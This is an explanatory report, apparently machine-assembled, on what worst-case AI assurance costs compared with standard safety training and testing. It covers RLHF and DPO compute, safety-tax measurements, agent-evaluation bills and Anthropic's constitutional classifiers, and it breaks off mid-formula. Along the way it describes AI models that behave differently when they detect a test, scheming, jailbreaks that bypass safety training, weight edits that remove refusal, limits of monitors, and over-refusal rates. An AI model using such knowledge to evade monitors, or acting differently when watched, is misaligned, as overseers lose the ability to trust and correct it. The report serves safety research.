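# What worst-case AI assurance costs, compared with standard safety training and testing

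## What is being compared and how costs are counted

Worst-case AI assurance is evidence or protection that should hold even when an AI model, or a person using it, is trying to cause a failure. Most safety work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, aims for a lower standard. Developers train a model to behave well and then test whether it does. Worst-case methods add costs to this standard training and testing, and the size of those costs matters commercially. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, points out that firms investing heavily in risk reduction may fall behind rivals that prioritise speed.

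### The standard safety package

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The developer then adjusts it in post-training, where the main safety technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, the developer usually trains another model to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that score well. In some variants, an AI model supplies the ratings. Bengio and colleagues note that human approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour. One known side effect of training for it is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

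Behavioural evaluation comes next. Testers give the model prompts or tasks and score what it does. They may use a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts) or red teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker. The standard safety package is post-training on feedback followed by behavioural evaluation.

A model can pass all of these tests and still fail badly on an input nobody tried. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench. Suppose one model produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts and a safer one does so once in 2,000. The worse model gets through all 520 prompts without a harmful response about 59% of the time, and the safer one about 77% of the time. A tester who began with even odds between the two should therefore still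 put the chance of having the worse model at about 44%, so the clean result is barely evidence that the model is the safer one.

The number of clean prompts a tester needs is roughly

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

where p is the harm rate the tester wants to rule out, r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of p (one half in the example), and τ is the factor by which a clean result should multiply the odds of the worse model. For a tenfold drop in those odds τ is 0.1. A harm that turns up once in 100 prompts then takes about 460 prompts, so AdvBench is big enough. At once in 1,000 the formula gives about 4,600, and at once in 100,000 about 460,000, well past the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a practical ceiling. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are roughly independent of one another. Near-duplicates would make a real benchmark weaker than its length suggests.

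Benchmarks still have value, and Kaur argues against people who call them worthless. Testers can also gather evidence without adding prompts. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. Those success rates are illustrative, and a campaign costs far more than a prompt.

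A model with a low failure rate on typical prompts can still have a failure that a determined user finds in an afternoon, because a benchmark only samples requests, while an attacker searches for one that works. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got around safety training, and a crowdsourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

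The hardest problem arises when the model can distinguish a test from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that two models with different dispositions can behave identically in tests but differently in use, so test behaviour alone cannot rule out the bad one. Adding more prompts that the model can recognise as tests does not help. This objection has already been raised against a real safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In that case, Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the complaint that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that they were enough to support so serious a claim. Traditional safety engineering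 would add formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

### The worst-case methods

A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or actions while the model runs, and can block an action or alert a person. Using another language model as the monitor is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Activation probes are cheaper to run. They are small classifiers that work on the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text. Developers often chain monitors into a cascade, where a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) escalates cases from activation probes to a model-based reviewer,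 then to an investigative agent, then to automated investigation, and finally to human responders.

Trusted monitoring is a form of runtime monitoring in which a weaker model that the developer trusts checks a stronger model that the developer doesn't trust. The weaker model is less likely to be capable of colluding or deceiving, but it may also miss things. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it has more compute to reason with, and that the gain is steeper when it can also read the agent's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before acting. So a developer can make up for some of the monitor's weakness by giving it more compute.

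Whether a given monitor can be trusted is a separate question. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They propose six claims about monitoring for outside evaluators to test. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use, would catch a rogue agent, and are trusted. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

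Adversarial training moves the effort back into training. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards), and train the model to handle them properly. They can train against a failure only once they have examples of it, so they keep retraining as attackers find new failures.

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal workings for goals or behaviour that tests may miss. Auditors might look for internal signs of deception or of awareness that the model is being tested. The tools rely on large simplifying assumptions and can give misleading results.

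Formal checks aim for a certified guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set. This is the strongest of these forms of evidence, but it covers only the inputs in that set. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that such methods could not yet scale to large models.

### Four kinds of cost

Compute is the easiest cost to express as a number. Engineers usually count it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. Compute costs also include memory. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) measures peak memory use in gigabytes per batch of inputs, because that determines what hardware the system needs.

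Latency, or delay, is usually measured end to end, from the user's input to the complete output. It is only loosely related to compute. A monitor running alongside the model may use a lot of compute without adding any delay, while a small check that must finish before the answer appears adds its full running time.

The capability cost is what the model can no longer do, or no longer does as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax, also called the alignment tax, as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data. Measuring it properly requires two models that differ only in their safety training, and outsiders seldom have such a pair. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead compares four open models with "abliterated" copies, whose weights have been edited to remove the internal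 direction tied to refusing requests. This is a sensible workaround, but it probably understates the tax, because any damage from safety training that is unrelated to refusal remains in both versions and doesn't show up in the comparison.

False refusals are a loss of capability that ordinary benchmarks can miss entirely. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a safety system blocks. It depends heavily on which requests are used. A set of harmless questions about poisons and explosives will produce a much higher rate than a day of ordinary traffic.

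Engineering labour covers the people who build monitors, run red teams, carry out audits and answer alarms. Developers rarely publish figures for it. Relying on staff can also cause delays. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026, a flagged run stops if staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the safety tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques whose tax is low. That seems right about adoption, but it is better to count engineering labour separately from lost benchmark performance, since engineer-months and benchmark points cannot be added together.

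Developers can also avoid losing capability by spending more on compute. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes replacing a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is equally capable and easier to monitor, but its compute costs more. A study that reported only capability would leave out this added cost.

### One-off and recurring costs

Some costs come once per model and others come with every query. If F is the one-off cost, N the number of queries the model answers in its lifetime, and c the cost that recurs each time, then

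cost per query = F / N + c

A hypothetical round of adversarial training that uses 50,000 GPU-hours works out to 0.18 GPU-seconds per query over a billion queries. A monitor that uses half a GPU-second per query needs little compute upfront, but after 360 million queries it has used more than the training round. Recurring compute is therefore most of the total for a popular chatbot, while one-off compute may be nearly all of it for an internal research model with little traffic.

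| Method | Mostly one-off | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety package | Feedback collection, post-training, tests before release | Little, apart from any false refusals |
| Runtime monitoring | Building and testing the monitor | Compute on each check, possible delay, staff to answer alerts |
| Adversarial training | Search for attacks, extra training | Any lost capability or added false refusals |
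| Interpretability audit | Auditors' time, compute for analysis | None, unless the developer keeps a probe running |
| Formal checks | Writing the specification, finding the proof | Depends on the method: some need extra computation per input |

The label "one-off" is slightly inaccurate. A proof about one set of weights no longer applies after the developer retrains the model, and a new attack can require another round of adversarial training. A company that releases several models a year pays these costs several times a year.

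*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method's training compute with that of rival methods and separately reports how long the method's central operation takes per call. This separation makes the paper easier to use than most. Removing ten internal directions instead of one adds at most about 0.01 milliseconds per call, and a reader given only that figure could have wrongly concluded that the method needs almost no extra compute.

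### Overhead and its base

Overhead is a ratio:

overhead = extra resource used / base

A monitor's percentage overhead depends on the base, which is the amount its compute is divided by. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, of which 60 go to inference, the running of trained models to produce output. A monitor checks half of that inference, or 30 units, and itself uses 6 units. Its overhead is 20% of the inference it checks, 10% of all inference, and 6% of the company's compute.

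Smaller ambiguities remain. If the 6 units are added to the original 100, the monitor uses 6% of the original total but 5.7% of the new one. "Half of inference" might mean half of the queries or half of the compute, and these can differ widely because one long agent run may use as much compute as thousands of short chats.

The 20% in The Next Web's headline is OpenAI's estimate as a share of the inference compute that its system monitors. The company did not disclose how much of its total compute that covers, so outsiders cannot convert the figure to a share of the total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their compute in GPU-hours by type of workload, with monitoring as a separate category. The proposal is meant to help verify a slowdown in AI development, but such a log would also provide the data needed for this conversion.

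### Four questions for any cost figure

A cost figure is hard to use unless readers know what base it is compared with, who measured it, whether the level of protection stayed constant, and whether outsiders can repeat the measurement.

A cost given as a share of a total should be stated with both the total and its unit, because a share of GPU-hours may differ from a share of queries or of money.

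Cost figures for running systems nearly always come from the developer, because only the developer has the logs. Its incentives are mixed, since a low figure makes a product look efficient and a high one can show commitment to safety or serve as an argument against regulation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own account of how it allocates compute and describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company to check such numbers. Academic researchers also have a stake when they compare their own method with somebody else's.

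Published comparisons most often leave open the question about protection. A monitor with 5% overhead that stops half of all attacks can't be compared on overhead alone with one that has 20% overhead and stops nearly all of them. A fair comparison fixes the attacks, the number of attempts and the false refusal rate before comparing costs. Kaur stresses that a measured harm rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule and the assumed attacker as well as on the model, so percentages from different papers can't be compared directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, handled this by recording each defence's robustness together with its reported loss of usefulness, and by avoiding numerical comparisons between papers whose protocols measured different things.

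Whether an experiment can be repeated depends mostly on access to the models. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun one on openly released models, such as the Llama and Qwen models in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. This is harder with leading systems. Bengio and colleagues report that developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies hold internal models more capable than any they release. The figures that outsiders can check therefore come mostly from models weaker than those worst-case methods are mainly meant for.

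## What standard safety training and behavioural testing cost

Training a model on feedback and testing it takes few resources compared with building the model. In the five published accounts below, post-training took between 0.2% and 16% of the total, and only part of that went on safety. The effect on capability is much less settled. Published losses range from nothing to about 31 benchmark points, depending on the safety data and the training method.

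### The steps of RLHF and what each one uses

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer then pays people to compare the model's answers, so most of the cost at this step is wages. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training method later chatbots followed.

Training the reward model, which predicts those preferences, takes little compute because the dataset is small.

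The reinforcement learning step uses much more. The model has to answer many prompts for the reward model to score, and generating the answers is slow because a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, post-training used well below 10% of its chips' arithmetic capacity. Generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluation steps and small batches left the chips idle most of the time.

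Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs themselves. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β sets how strongly the preferences count, and σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from rejected answers to chosen ones. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, point out that DPO is much cheaper than full RLHF but still needs a lot of memory, since the frozen copy has to be kept alongside the model in training.

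For maths and code, a short program can often check whether an answer is right, so developers use the program in place of a reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the popularity of these verifiable rewards to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Much of the reinforcement learning described in recent technical reports therefore trains reasoning and has little to do with safety.

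### Post-training as a share of total compute

The figures below come from the developers' own reports. The InstructGPT figures are from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and the DeepSeek-V3 figures are from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base, and the company later published the GPU-hours for that work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its data and training code along with its models.

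| Model | Total | Post-training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 3,705 petaflop/s-days | 65 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million GPU-hours | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.93 million GPU-hours | 147,000 | 5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 56 days on one cluster | 9 days | 16% |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 GPU-hours | 4,000 | 1.6% |

(A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The InstructGPT and R1 totals add post-training to the cost of the base model.)

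The two DeepSeek rows are the most informative to compare because both models were built from the same base model. Turning it into a chat model took 0.2% of the compute, and turning it into a reasoning model took 5%. The extra compute went to reasoning, so a rising post-training share is poor evidence that safety training is using more compute.

Unlike the other percentages, Olmo's 16% is a share of elapsed days. Ettinger and colleagues had 1,024 GPUs reserved throughout, and at $2 per GPU-hour the 56 days come to $2.75 million. The nine days of post-training included plenty of repetition and waiting. For SFT, they tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, with 256 GPUs on each, then took about 12 more hours to evaluate, merge and confirm checkpoints. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. After the release, they continued their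 best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. The extra training used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what the base model took.

Post-training's share of EngGPT2's compute also depends on the unit. It used 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only about 0.6% of the arithmetic operations, because the chips were idle so much of the time. GPU-hours are the better measure of cost. At the report's rate of €2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost about €8,000.

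These prices cover only machines, not salaries, annotators' wages or the research that produced the recipe. Olmo's developers worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why the safety part is hard to separate

A person comparing two answers may be judging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness at once, and the reward model learns the mixture. DeepSeek-R1's training combined aims in a similar way on a larger scale. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a late stage fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general queries. The final stage then combined reasoning problems with preference training. DeepSeek said this final stage was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning.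 Nobody outside the company could divide the stage's GPU-hours between those aims, and people inside might not be able to either.

The share of training examples that concern safety gives a rough estimate of what safety training costs. *Alignment Pretraining* used the open post-training data from Olmo 3's Instruct version, in which about 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations (7%) and 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs (just under 10%) concern safety. If 7–10% of Olmo's nine days of post-training had gone on safety, the cost would have been about $30,000 to $45,000, or between 1% and 2% of the $2.75 million. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because examples vary in length, the nine days were spent on the Think version of the model, and more than half of that time went on reinforcement learning, where the share of safety examples may be quite different.

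Even a perfect count would not settle how much of the cost to attribute to safety. A developer who dropped every safety example would still need the preference data, the training software and most of the staff, so the saving would be smaller than safety's proportional share. Some data also serves both safety and usefulness. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko fine-tuned on 1,000 safety preferences and added another 1,000 ordinary or harmless examples to keep the model useful. The safety training was the only reason to include those extra examples.

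### The safety tax in reasoning models

The safety tax is easier to put a number on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

safety tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after

A positive number is a loss. The starting model matters, as do the benchmarks, and experiments differ on both.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published losses in accuracy. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason at length. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with the same short reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning written for each question. They then measured accuracy on competition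 maths (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader maths set (MATH-500), and counted how many of 1,000 harmful prompts got a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
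| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 points after training on SafeChain and by 30.91 points after training on DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. This is probably because its 1,000 examples all used the same short thought, which taught the model to stop thinking early on maths problems as well as harmful requests.

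Two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B-Instruct gave mixed results. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1.01 points, but it also did less for safety, cutting harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what this one already wrote. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.08 points, and the model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

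The 30-point loss is too large to be noise, but the 7.09-point average loss with SafeChain is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point drop there amounts to three problems, which account for nearly half of that average. The paper that introduced SafeChain reported that it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues dispute this.

This safety training used very little compute, and nearly all of its cost came from other sources. DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs and SafeChain took about fifteen, so each used about two GPU-hours or less.

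### Reducing the loss by constraining the training

If the tax depends so much on how the training goes, a better method should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tried this with the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. They propose that a step towards safety often also moves the model along directions that matter for its other abilities.

They estimate those directions from small sets of ordinary data, about 200 examples per ability, and then remove them from every safety step:

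g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, and U holds the mutually perpendicular directions to protect. The remaining gradient, g′, has no component along any of them. The protected directions go out of date as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps. The guarantee covers only small steps and only the abilities in the reference data.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO. Across six general benchmarks, ordinary training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 5.1 points, and the constrained version lowered it by 1.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 6.3 and 1.4 points. Most of the loss from ordinary training was on a few benchmarks. Llama lost 24 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only two on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so an evaluation that used MMLU alone would have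 found hardly any loss.

On Llama, however, the constrained version scored lower than ordinary training on two of the four safety tests and higher on the other two. On WildChat, it scored 45.8, compared with 59.4 for ordinary training. Some of the recovered capability may therefore have come from weaker safety training. On Qwen, the safety scores were closer together.

The paper's headline figure, a rise in "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen, is a poor guide to this. The published scores reproduce it if each benchmark's change is calculated as a percentage of its starting score. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen scored 3.33% before training, 0.53% after ordinary training and 3.03% after training with the constraint. Because Qwen's starting score was so low, that 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points in the headline rise. Sun and colleagues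 do warn readers to look at the individual benchmarks.

The constraint also makes training slower. In the SFT-only comparison, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes and constrained training took 2 hours 56 minutes, about 60% longer. Training with general data mixed in, the older remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes. At this scale, reducing the tax adds an hour or two of machine time.

### When some scores rise

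Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's November 2026 paper shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of benchmarks. Their method, ABS-Align, goes a step beyond the standard package. It identifies the small set of neurons that a model's refusals depend on, switches them off gradually during DPO training so that the model has to learn to refuse by other routes, and then switches them back on. The aim is to make the safety training harder for an attacker to remove. They report these changes in general benchmarks, where a minus sign means a loss:

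| Model | ARC | WinoGrande | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +9.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.67 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 | +14.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.60 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 | +13.78 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.09 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 | +11.75 |

Every model's average score across all five benchmarks rose, so the safety tax is negative. Without TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, three of the four averages fell by between 0.3 and 1.4 points and Llama-3-8B's rose by 0.3. Whether there was a tax therefore depends on whether truthfulness counts as a general capability or as a goal of safety training. Treating it as a goal seems more natural, since honesty is a standard aim of feedback training. Three of the models then show a small tax, though some of the individual changes are small enough to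 be noise.

The paper's ablation tests, which remove one part of the method at a time, include a version of Gemma-2-2B with no neurons switched off. This amounts to plain DPO, so it is the paper's closest match to the standard package. That version gained 0.09 points on ARC and lost 0.39 on WinoGrande. It also refused 7% of harmless prompts, up from 2% for the original model.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Deep Refusal, a rival defence, on Llama-3-8B. It scored about 5 points higher than the undefended model on WinoGrande and nearly 8 higher on HellaSwag, but it refused 48% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the undefended model. ABS-Align's refusal rates were between 1% and 4%, but the test used only 100 prompts, and training had included 150 others from the same collection. Its refusal rate on unfamiliar requests could well be higher.

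### Do these losses carry over to leading models?

There are good reasons to doubt it. The models in these experiments have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues tested whether their method scales only up to 7 billion. Most of the starting models had already been through safety training at Meta, Google or Alibaba. For those models, the experiments measure only the effect of further safety training, because the "before" scores were taken after the first round.

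The training is also cruder than a leading developer's. Huang and colleagues describe their pipeline as simplified. It applies one small safety dataset at the end, with a single learning rate, whereas DeepSeek trained for harmlessness and reasoning together, and Olmo's developers compared four learning rates for SFT alone. A company that saw a 30-point drop in maths would change its training method and try again. The worst published losses therefore look more like a result of careless safety training than of safety training in general.

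Safety training may still reduce leading models' abilities. Developers choose which checkpoint to release after looking at benchmark scores, so any remaining loss is most likely to be in abilities they didn't test. More careful experiments are possible but expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models from scratch that differed only in their data about AI, with examples of well-behaved AI systems added for one of them. Its worst average loss across seven benchmarks was 4 points. Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at Olmo's rate. A comparable pair of frontier models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no developer has a commercial reason to build the one without safety training.

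### What a round of testing costs

The simplest safety tests, which use fixed prompts, cost very little. In September 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most expensive models available. At those prices, a 200-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs about 4 cents. Kaur's formula requires 4,600 clean prompts for a harm rate of one in 1,000, which would cost about $190, and 460,000 for a rate of one in 100,000, which would cost about $19,000. These figures exclude the cost of grading the answers.

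Testing agents costs far more, because each task involves many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. These benchmarks measure ability, but safety tests of agents are run in much the same way, so they should cost a similar amount.

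Costs vary widely around the average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tabulated the costs of 242 HAL runs. A run on the 50 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini had a median cost of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the median was $140 and the maximum $2,829. Running one agent on the whole HAL set typically cost about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives more recent figures from another leaderboard, where a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a long coding benchmark, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

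At SWE-bench's median of $3.26 per task, the 4,600 clean trials in Kaur's example would cost about $15,000, and 460,000 would cost $1.5 million. Running enough trials to rule out rare failures in agents therefore soon becomes expensive.

Token prices explain part of the spread, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost over 100 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, explains a good deal more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two HAL runs on the same web-browsing benchmark. One agent scored 40% for $1,577, and another, with a different model and scaffold, scored 42% for $171.

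Cost totals are also somewhat uncertain because some ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated input, and because providers count tokens differently. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated costs for 58,197 HAL task records using one standard method and found that inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents. HAL's dollar figures are accurate enough to show the rough size of a bill, but probably not to show which of two similar agents is cheaper. They also reflect what an outside customer pays, whereas a developer testing its own model pays only for the compute.

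### Repeats, graders and set-up

HAL ran each configuration once, which is a weak test of behaviour that happens only sometimes. If an agent does something harmful in 10% of its attempts at a task, a single attempt misses it 90% of the time, and eight attempts still miss it 43% of the time. Hugging Face estimates that running each configuration eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. It also cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

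Grading the results adds to the cost of testing. A program can check whether code works, but a person or another model has to judge open-ended output. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. According to Hugging Face, running one agent costs about $8,000, and grading with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, adds $1,320. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, about twice as much as the run.

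Hugging Face's table leaves out human graders, and these accounts generally give human work in hours or not at all. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, used 71 attempts by human experts as its comparison, each limited to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours of skilled labour. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software for it, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week. They also had to discard results that had cost a significant amount to produce, after an inspection of the logs showed that one scaffold had leaked benchmark data to the agent.

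Researchers have found ways to shorten benchmarks, but these are less useful for safety testing than for ranking agents. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of the work and still ranks agents in nearly the right order. The shortened tests are much worse at predicting an agent's actual score. A ranking is enough for a company choosing between coding agents, but a safety tester usually needs the failure rate. On a safety benchmark, the filter would also remove the tasks that nearly every model passes, where a rare, serious failure is most likely to appear.

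All of these sums are small compared with the training budget of a leading model. Even $320,000 is only 0.3% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The burden falls mostly on outside testers, who have no such budget and are also limited by time and access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some of them describe getting days with a new model where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection, shared with other testers, that caps how much they can run.

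Harder tests also bring new expenses. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy these on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running models on it.

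## Measurements from deployed systems: classifiers against misuse

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented case of a worst-case safeguard getting cheaper. They are runtime monitors that stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, even when the user tries a jailbreak. The system Anthropic described in early 2025 added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model it guarded. Its January 2026 successor adds about 1%. Both figures come from Anthropic and measure slightly different things.

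### The 2025 system and its 23.7%

The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a language model to write many example conversations with allowed and blocked content, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both are fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

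The 23.7% is an estimate from list prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They then priced the tokens that each model would have to process:

overhead = h(N + M) / (aN + bM)

Here N and M are the numbers of input and output tokens, h is the classifiers' price per input token, and a and b are the guarded model's prices per input and output token. The classifiers produce almost no output, so their cost comes only from input tokens.

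The calculation is easy to repeat. On Anthropic's 2025 price list, Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80 per million input tokens, and Sonnet 3.5 cost $3 for input and $15 for output. The classifiers therefore cost 1.59 cents per exchange and Sonnet costs 6.71 cents, which gives 23.8%, a tenth of a point from the published figure. The same price list shows how much the percentage depends on the guarded model:

| Guarded model | Model's cost per exchange | Overhead of the same two classifiers |
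|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1.8 cents | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.7 cents | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.5 cents | 5% |

A developer could cut the overhead to a fifth by moving the classifiers from Sonnet to Opus, without making them any more efficient.

List prices also measure compute only imperfectly, since they include whatever profit margin Anthropic chose for each model. Sharma and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the classifiers read each answer once, when it was complete, although the real system checks answers as they appear. That assumption probably makes the 23.7% figure too low, for a reason that became clear only with the next design.

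### Reading the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 design further and found a structural weakness. A classifier that sees only the answer may lack the context to judge it. They replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it.

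This was safer than their version of the earlier pair but used about 50% more compute. They attributed the increase to using a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, to check the answers.

Under the 2025 pricing method, that change should have barely affected the cost. Inputs were about 32 times as long as outputs, so reading the answers accounted for only 3% of the classifiers' cost. The 50% increase suggests that checking an answer repeatedly while the model writes it costs far more than reading it once at the end. This is a reason to doubt the 23.7% figure, but it isn't enough to correct it, because the traffic may also have changed between the two papers.

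### The cascade

The next step was to stop running the expensive classifier on everything, by putting a cheaper one in front of it in a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

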